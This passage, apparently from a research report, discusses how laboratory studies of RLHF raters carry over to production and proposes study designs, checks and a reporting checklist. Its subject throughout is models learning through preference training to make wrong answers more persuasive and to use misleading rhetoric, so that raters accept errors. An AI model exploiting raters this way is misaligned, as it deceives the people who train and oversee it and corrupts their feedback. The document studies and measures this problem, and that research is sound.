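Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, explain why direction carries over more easily than size. They borrow a model from the economists Armin Falk and James Heckman, in which an outcome depends on all of its causes:

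Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

Here Y could be the false positive rate, X₁ the amount of preference training, and the other Xs all the other causes, such as raters' time and the difficulty of the task. The size of X₁'s effect carries over from the laboratory to commercial training only if it doesn't depend on the other Xs and each additional unit of X₁ changes Y by the same amount. The direction of the effect carries over if more X₁ always moves Y the same way, whatever the values of the other Xs.

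Kessler and Vesterlund give the example of auctions in which the winner tends to overpay because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimates the item's value. Experiments with students found that adding bidders raised the seller's revenue. Kessler and Vesterlund expect that adding bidders would also raise revenue among oil company executives, but they don't expect the increase to be the same size.

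Rater studies don't meet the conditions for predicting the size of an effect. The same increase in the odds of accepting an error raises the acceptance rate by far fewer percentage points on easy questions than on hard ones. The conditions for predicting direction are less demanding, but studies may not meet those either. In the example with clumsy and charming agreement, one round of training lowered the share of agreeing answers and the next two raised it.

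Reversals also happen in practice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* describes how the social psychologist Greg Mitchell compared 217 pairs of laboratory and field results. The pairs mostly agreed, but in 30 of them, or 14 percent, the field result went in the opposite direction. Agreement was best in workplace research and worse in social psychology. This does not mean that any particular rater study has a 14 percent chance of pointing the wrong way, and Mitchell himself advises judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

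Several laboratory results that point in the same direction are more convincing than one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. Training substantially raised the share of answers that received the highest satisfaction rating, to more than 80 percent. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements after training. This supports the direction of the effect that Wen and colleagues found with different tasks and a different measure. It does not help estimate how many more wrong answers raters accept, because the study measured misleading language rather than wrong answers that raters approved.

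### Mook's defense of artificial experiments

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended "external invalidity", arguing that many experiments do not need to resemble ordinary life because their purpose is not to predict it. Some test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory. Others show what can happen, even if it rarely does. He added that an artificial setting can even strengthen a general conclusion.

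Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thinks this may concede too much, because artificial evidence is sometimes what a theory needs. Suppose a road is wet, and we want to know whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the wet road, but somebody could have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a tall tree are better evidence of rain, even though they look nothing like a road, because washing the road wouldn't wet them.

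The same reasoning supports Wen and colleagues' use of matched questions. The comparison is artificial, but a company's ordinary records could not show whether raters missed errors because the errors were more persuasive or because the questions were harder.

Mook's defense does not cover everything people want from such a study. Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice and their result as a warning about it, so they were making a prediction about what happens outside the laboratory. A company deciding how much to spend on checking labels also needs to know how large the problem is, and showing that the problem can happen does not help much with that.

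A laboratory effect is stronger evidence when it appears under artificial conditions that work against it than under conditions that favor it. Wen and colleagues' raters were motivated and had the story in front of them, so their mistakes are good evidence that people can be fooled. But the model did not have the story, which favored the effect, so the reading run is poor evidence about training in which the model can find the correct answers.

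### Bounds for the programming result

Someone who needs a size can still use a laboratory result, as long as they state how uncertain it becomes when they transfer it. This takes five steps:

1. Name the claim (existence, direction or size) and the production pipeline it concerns.
2. List the differences between the study and that pipeline.
3. For each difference, decide whether it raises or lowers the effect, and give a range with its source. Mark a range as a guess if it has no source.
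4. Look for differences that change one another's effects.
5. Add up all the lowest values and all the highest values, and report both totals.

Suppose a company trains a current coding model partly on raters' preferences, and we want to know how much this changes the false positive rate for wrong programs. In the laboratory, the rate rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. This multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong program by about 2.2, a factor whose natural logarithm is 0.78. Using logarithms lets us add the adjustments and keeps the final rate between 0 and 100 percent.

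The evidence in the table concerns only the likely direction of each adjustment. All of the ranges are invented for illustration.

| Difference in production | Evidence on the direction | Invented range |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and fuller tests replace the two easiest tests | The easiest tests missed much the same errors as raters (Wen and colleagues) | −0.6 to +0.1 |
| Programs can be longer than 384 tokens | The limit may have made code denser (Chandna and colleagues) | −0.2 to 0 |
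| Raters have different time, pay and screening | Workers' accounts of deadlines, and the effect of screening on the rise | −0.1 to +0.3 |
| Raters have reviewers, tools and AI assistance | Better labels (*Skywork-Reward-V2*), but reliance on wrong suggestions (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*) | −0.4 to +0.1 |
| The model is stronger and trains longer, in several rounds | Less visible errors (*Variation in Verification*), but less overoptimization (Wolf and colleagues) | −0.3 to +0.8 |
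| **Total** | | **−1.6 to +1.3** |

Adding these totals to 0.78 gives a range from −0.82 to +2.08. If the company's raters also accept 29.6 percent of wrong programs before training, they would accept between 16 and 77 percent after it, which is anywhere from 14 points lower to 48 points higher. None of the individual adjustments looks extreme, but anyone who accepted these ranges could not be sure whether training lowers the rate or raises it.

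The final rate also depends on the starting rate. If the company's raters accept only 10 percent of wrong programs before training, the same adjustments give a final rate between 5 and 47 percent.

These bounds treat the laboratory result as exact, but it came from only ten raters. Their overall error rate rose by 14.4 points. If the average rater's increase was close to that figure, the p-value of 0.049 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 29 points. If the false positive result has the same proportional uncertainty, the original bounds widen from 16–77 percent to 8–88 percent.

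The differences are unlikely to all take their most extreme values in the same direction. If the five adjustments were independent and combined like random errors, the bounds (again ignoring chance in the laboratory result) would narrow to between 28 and 62 percent. But some of them probably interact. If a stronger model's errors are harder for raters to spot, reviewers and AI tools may miss them too, so the last two rows would tend to be high or low together. If those two rows do move together, the bounds widen to between 24 and 66 percent.

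The table also shows which evidence would help most. The lowest and highest totals differ by 2.9. Uncertainty about how model strength and longer training affect raters' mistakes (the last row) accounts for 1.1 of that, while uncertainty about raters' time, pay and screening accounts for only 0.4. Under these invented ranges, evidence on the last row would therefore narrow the bounds more.

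## Designing a study closer to production

The bounds on the programming result are wide mainly because researchers have rarely varied the conditions that separate the laboratory from production. An academic team could vary three of these conditions (the raters' time, pay rule and interface) for about $20,000. Varying others would require repeated training or a company's cooperation.

### Choosing the link, the raters and the conditions

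A researcher should first decide which step in rater exploitation to test. A study of amplification needs the model's answers from before and after training, and the training must give the model a fair chance to earn reward by answering correctly.

The choice of raters depends on whose judgments the study is meant to predict. For annotator feedback, people who have done paid rating for a data vendor are the best choice. Recruiting through Prolific is quicker, but its participants may differ from a vendor's workforce. In their experiment with planted errors, Beck and colleagues found that attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than demographics did, so a study should measure those attitudes in any raters it recruits. If the work takes several sessions, the study should also recruit extra people, because only 39 percent of the people Beck and colleagues surveyed about AI completed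 the task a week later.

A study should copy production conditions that are public and cheap to reproduce, such as NVIDIA's guidelines for raters, and vary those that companies keep secret or that differ between companies.

### Why variation teaches more than a replica

Even a realistic replica of one company's pipeline gives only one number for one set of conditions, and those conditions can change quickly, as Google's rule on skipping prompts did. A study that tests more than one set of conditions can help companies estimate results for their own. Suppose a study finds that the false positive rate rises by 24 points when raters have 3 minutes and by 12 points when they have 15. A company that allows 9 minutes can then guess at a rise of about 18 points, and can revise the guess when it changes the limit.

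Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2022) make the general case for this approach, which they call integrative experiment design, in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*. They argue that social scientists usually vary one or two factors and fix the rest somewhat arbitrarily, which makes it hard to tell why two studies disagree. They propose that researchers list every dimension on which an experiment could vary, then run many experiments drawn from that space.

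In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 features of a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. They tested 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Depending on the condition, allowing players to punish one another raised the group's welfare by as much as 43 percent or lowered it by as much as 44 percent. Carefully replicating any one of these games could therefore have given a badly misleading answer about the others. Integrative experiments are still new, and MIT Sloan (2026) describes this study as the first empirical demonstration of the method.

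Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2023) object in *Representative design* that crossing conditions freely creates situations that never occur, and that nobody can tell which results apply to real ones. They prefer Brunswik's approach of defining the situations of interest and sampling from them. The objection has some merit here. For example, vendors may give long time limits mainly to experts, in which case a study that gives them to everyone would include combinations that are rare in practice. But outsiders don't have the list of real pipelines they would need to sample from. A reasonable compromise is to sample the questions from real use, take the time limits from the range that workers report, and cross the remaining conditions freely.

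### A design with 4,000 judgments

Suppose researchers train a model on questions with gold labels and select 250 of them. The model answers 150 wrongly both before and after training, and 100 correctly both times. The correct answers are there so that raters can't do well by rejecting everything. Raters judge the answers under every combination of three conditions:

- **Time:** a hard cap of 3 or 15 minutes.
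- **Pay:** a bonus for matching the gold label or for matching another rater.
- **Interface:** a verdict on one answer, or a choice between that answer and another.

With eight combinations, 250 questions and two versions of the model, the study needs 4,000 judgments. If raters use all their time, a judgment takes 9 minutes on average and the total is 600 hours. At $30 an hour, including bonuses, that costs $18,000 before platform fees and paid training. The actual cost should be a little lower because some raters will finish early.

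In the choice interface, raters compare each answer with another. A wrong answer should be paired with a correct one, and the comparison answer should be the same before and after training, so that any change in the results comes from the model. The outcome measure is how often raters choose the wrong answer.

A hundred raters could make 40 judgments each, in about six hours. Each rater should work under only one pay rule, because habits learned under one could carry over to the other, but the same rater can make ten judgments under each combination of time and interface. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of ways to evaluate language models in education, has a useful procedure for switching raters between conditions. Its raters alternated between two interfaces, and the researchers randomized which interface came first, the order of the pairs and which response appeared as choice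 A.

The agreement bonus depends on a second rater's judgment of the same answer, but the design collects only one judgment per answer under each combination of pay rule, interface and time limit. Researchers can pair each rater with the person who judged the same answer under the same pay rule and interface but with the other time limit. They should also set the two bonuses so that raters under each pay rule earn about the same on average. Otherwise, an effect of higher pay could be mistaken for an effect of the pay rule.

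With a fixed budget, adding questions to this study is usually more useful than adding raters per question. Korn and Welty (2026) simulated this tradeoff in *Building better AI benchmarks*, using data on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. Adding items helped more than adding raters when the aim was to check a model against the majority verdict, but capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. The eight judgments per answer in this design are enough for counting accepted errors but too few for questions of taste.

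### What each comparison would show

The main outcome is how much the share of wrong answers that raters accept rises after training. The table shows what a difference in that rise between conditions would mean.

| Comparison | Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 15 minutes | Smaller rise with 15 minutes | Studies with short limits overstate the effect for raters who have more time |
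| 3 or 15 minutes | Same rise | Extra time does not undo what the model learned |
| Accuracy or agreement bonus | Larger rise with the agreement bonus | Studies that pay for accuracy understate the effect where vendors reward agreement |
| Verdict or choice | Smaller rise with choices | False positive rates overstate the effect on preference labels |
| Time and pay together | Extra time helps only with the accuracy bonus | A longer limit is wasted on raters who gain nothing by checking |

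Verdicts and choices have different baseline error rates, because a rater who guesses between two answers picks the wrong one half the time. Researchers should therefore compare the two interfaces by the change in the odds of an error rather than the change in percentage points.

The design yields 2,400 judgments of wrong answers. Judgments by the same rater tend to be similar, so they are less informative than independent ones. Beck and colleagues allowed for a 25 percent increase in variance when planning their experiment. With the same allowance, the margin of error is about 4.5 points for the overall rise and about 9 points for the difference in the rise between two time limits, pay rules or interfaces. The study could probably distinguish a rise of 24 points from one of 12, but not from one of 18. For time and pay together, the margin is about 18 points, so the study could detect only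 a very large effect.

These margins don't show whether a second training run would produce the same tricks. Researchers could test this by taking the answers from three separately trained models, without buying more judgments. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, two more runs as long as those in the reanalysis by Chandna and colleagues would cost about $2,300.

It also helps to know what kind of errors the raters make. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split a label into parts:

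label = true value + item difficulty + rater tendency + situational noise

Researchers need to separate these parts because only the errors that raters share remain after averaging. Chew and colleagues recommend separating them by having many raters judge overlapping sets of items, repeating some judgments and recording the circumstances. If each of the hundred raters judged four answers again a week later, the 400 repeats would add 60 hours and $1,800.

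The design still leaves out questions without an answer key, long agent tasks and the effects of months of work. A small bonus is also a weak imitation of the risk of losing a job. The study varies time and pay only while people judge finished models, so it can't show how labels collected under those conditions would affect the next model.

### Checks before hiring raters

The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how a fault in training can undermine careful human measurements. A few inexpensive checks, most of them suggested by the reanalysis, would catch such faults early:

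1. Read the exact text that the policy and the reward model receive. Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to each programming problem and checked whether it survived the shortening. They also checked how many of the sample solutions were too long for the policy's output limit.
2. Ask people to answer some of the questions from that same text, without a time limit. If they do no better than chance, the policy has little opportunity to learn to be right.
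3. Give the reward model correct and incorrect answers with equally polished arguments, and see whether it scores the correct ones higher.
4. Count how often the starting model chooses each option, in case it already gives the same letter nearly every time.
5. Train one version with a reward for correct answers, plus a reward for good arguments when the answer is correct. If accuracy doesn't improve, the task offers no practical way to earn the reward honestly, and a failure under ordinary preference training is then uninformative.

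A study that passes all five still needs raters, because accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become more persuasive.

### Adding training rounds

Researchers have to train models on raters' labels to find out how those labels affect later models. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that collecting fresh labels each round is effective but expensive.

A small version is affordable. Two copies of a small model would first train on the same 2,000 comparisons. In each of the next two rounds, one copy would get 2,000 new comparisons of its own latest answers, and the other would get 2,000 new comparisons of the starting model's answers. Both would receive the same number of labels, so any difference between them should come from which model wrote the answers (or from chance, with only one run each). At three minutes each, the 10,000 comparisons would take 500 hours. Raters would then judge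 200 answers from each of six models: the starting model, the shared model after the first round, and the two copies after each later round. At five minutes per answer, this would add 100 hours, and the total cost would again be $18,000.

The reward model is the weak point of this design. If it is trained on 2,000 comparisons, less than a quarter of what Wen and colleagues used, it may be so inaccurate that the policy learns to get high scores with outputs that no person would accept.

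Simulated raters can supply any number of labels. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the labeler also defined quality, so it could never be wrong. A simulation of rater exploitation needs an answer key and a separate model of human mistakes. Researchers could fit that model to the 4,000 judgments.

Researchers can easily build the answer into such a simulation. Suppose people accept 40 percent of wrong answers that score 5 for confidence on a ten-point scale and 60 percent of those that score 7. A standard logistic curve through these points predicts that they will accept 84 percent at a score of 10. The policy will therefore learn to sound as confident as possible, and the simulation will show severe exploitation. Real raters might find such an answer suspicious, but no one tested this. The simulation can also miss real exploitation, because the policy can't exploit a weakness that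 the researchers left out.

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) warn in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that evaluating synthetic data becomes circular once people are removed from the process. The remedy is to send a sample of answers after every simulated round to real raters whose judgments were not used to fit the simulation, and to stop trusting the simulation when its predictions fail.

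### Experiments inside live collection

A developer or vendor can run a much more direct test by randomly varying conditions during raters' normal work. Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons, giving raters 15 minutes each for 5,000 of them and five minutes each for the rest. The longer limit adds at most 833 hours of work, which would cost $12,500 at $15 an hour. Experts without a time limit then check 1,000 comparisons from each group. If raters choose the wrong answer about 20 percent of the time, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' error rates is about 3.5 percentage points. The company could also train a separate reward model on each group's labels and compare how the two models score persuasive wrong answers.

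A study of pay rules would do better to assign them to whole teams rather than to individual raters, because raters talk to one another and a bonus for agreement also changes what a rater's peers do.

Hidden re-checks are easier to arrange because nobody's working conditions change. The company sends a random sample of old comparisons to new raters or experts without showing them the original choice. OpenAI similarly had second raters assess answers that others had called flawless. Repeating the check after every training round would show whether serious errors were becoming more common among the preferred answers. If about 6 percent of preferred answers contain serious errors, the company can estimate that share to within 1.5 percentage points from a sample of 1,000.

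Old records can also contain natural experiments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes in raters' choices when a company revises its guidelines, switches models or changes a vendor policy. Public preference datasets often include timestamps, but they less reliably show which labels came from the same rater, and they usually lack task assignments and workloads. If the datasets included all of this, outsiders could compare a rater's choices before and after a rule change such as Google's.

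Developers do not appear to have published a randomized experiment on time or pay in live preference labeling. Other fields have precedents for researchers and practitioners cooperating on field experiments. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on AI-assisted evaluation of early-stage innovations, and two of its coauthors work at MIT Solve, a program that supports social entrepreneurs.

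### Consent and confidentiality

Raters in a live experiment are both workers and research subjects, and companies may have different rules for each. According to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind sends studies of research participants to an institutional review board, which protects human subjects. It sends projects that hire data workers to an internal group that includes ethics, legal and security staff. Those projects must, without exception, pay data workers a living wage and give them a way to contact the researchers. An experiment on pay belongs in both categories. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter say that research on labelers' accuracy and bias clearly involves human subjects.

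Raters may not feel free to refuse to take part if they could lose work by doing so. An outside organization could keep the consent records, so that managers never learn who declined. The company can tell raters that conditions will vary and that it will re-check some labels, without saying which. It should vary conditions only by adding time or bonuses to the normal terms. The experiment can then measure only the effect of improving conditions, but nobody earns less for taking part.

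Current disclosure laws do not require companies to release timing or agreement records, so any release would be voluntary. Companies could protect raters and clients by replacing names with random codes, grouping times into bands and leaving out written reasons, which can reveal who wrote them. For more sensitive records, outside researchers could send their analysis code to the company and receive only the totals.

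### A reporting checklist

Papers often omit the details needed to compare one labeling study with another. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) examined 200 papers that applied machine learning, 45 of which involved original human labeling. Of these, 31 gave no information about pay, and only seven gave any details of labelers' training.

Survey researchers have long known that such details change people's answers. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter 2024) applies survey methods to labeling. People who labeled tweets flagged fewer of them as the task went on, so researchers should randomize the order. Layout also affected labels in an experiment cited by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, where the share of items labeled as offensive ranged from 52 to 59 percent across five versions of one screen. A "don't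 know" option seems fairly safe, since fewer than 3 percent of labelers chose it in one experiment and the other labels hardly changed. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter also recommend testing instructions on a few people first and recording how long each screen takes.

Polling offers a model for disclosure. Since 2014, members of an initiative by the American Association for Public Opinion Research have agreed to publish their question wording, recruitment methods and weighting. Their polls have been more accurate than other firms' polls, perhaps because careful firms are more willing to join.

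The checklist below combines these recommendations with the conditions most likely to affect rater exploitation.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Which link the study tests, which pipelines it is meant to inform, and whether it claims existence, direction or size |
| Questions | Where they came from, how the researchers selected them, and who or what supplied the gold labels |
| Model training | The exact text given to the policy and the reward model, the number of runs and rounds, and accuracy before and after training with both the ordinary and the gold-label reward |
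| Raters | Recruitment, expertise, experience of paid rating, attitudes to AI, and how many people the researchers removed and why |
| Time | The limit, what happens when it expires, and how long raters actually took |
| Pay | The hourly or per-item rate, the bonus rule, pay for training, and what a rater could lose through a bad score |
| Instructions | The full guidelines and examples, the training, and any changes during the study |
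| Interface | Screenshots, the order of items and answers, and whether raters could skip or answer "not sure" |
| Tools | Access to source texts, search and AI, and how the researchers checked for forbidden AI use |
| Quality control | Test items, agreement filters, the share of labels removed, and the results with those labels restored |
| Results | Wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, before and after training, with uncertainty that accounts for differences between raters, questions and training runs |
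| Data and ethics | Individual judgments with random rater codes, the consent procedure, and who reviewed the study |
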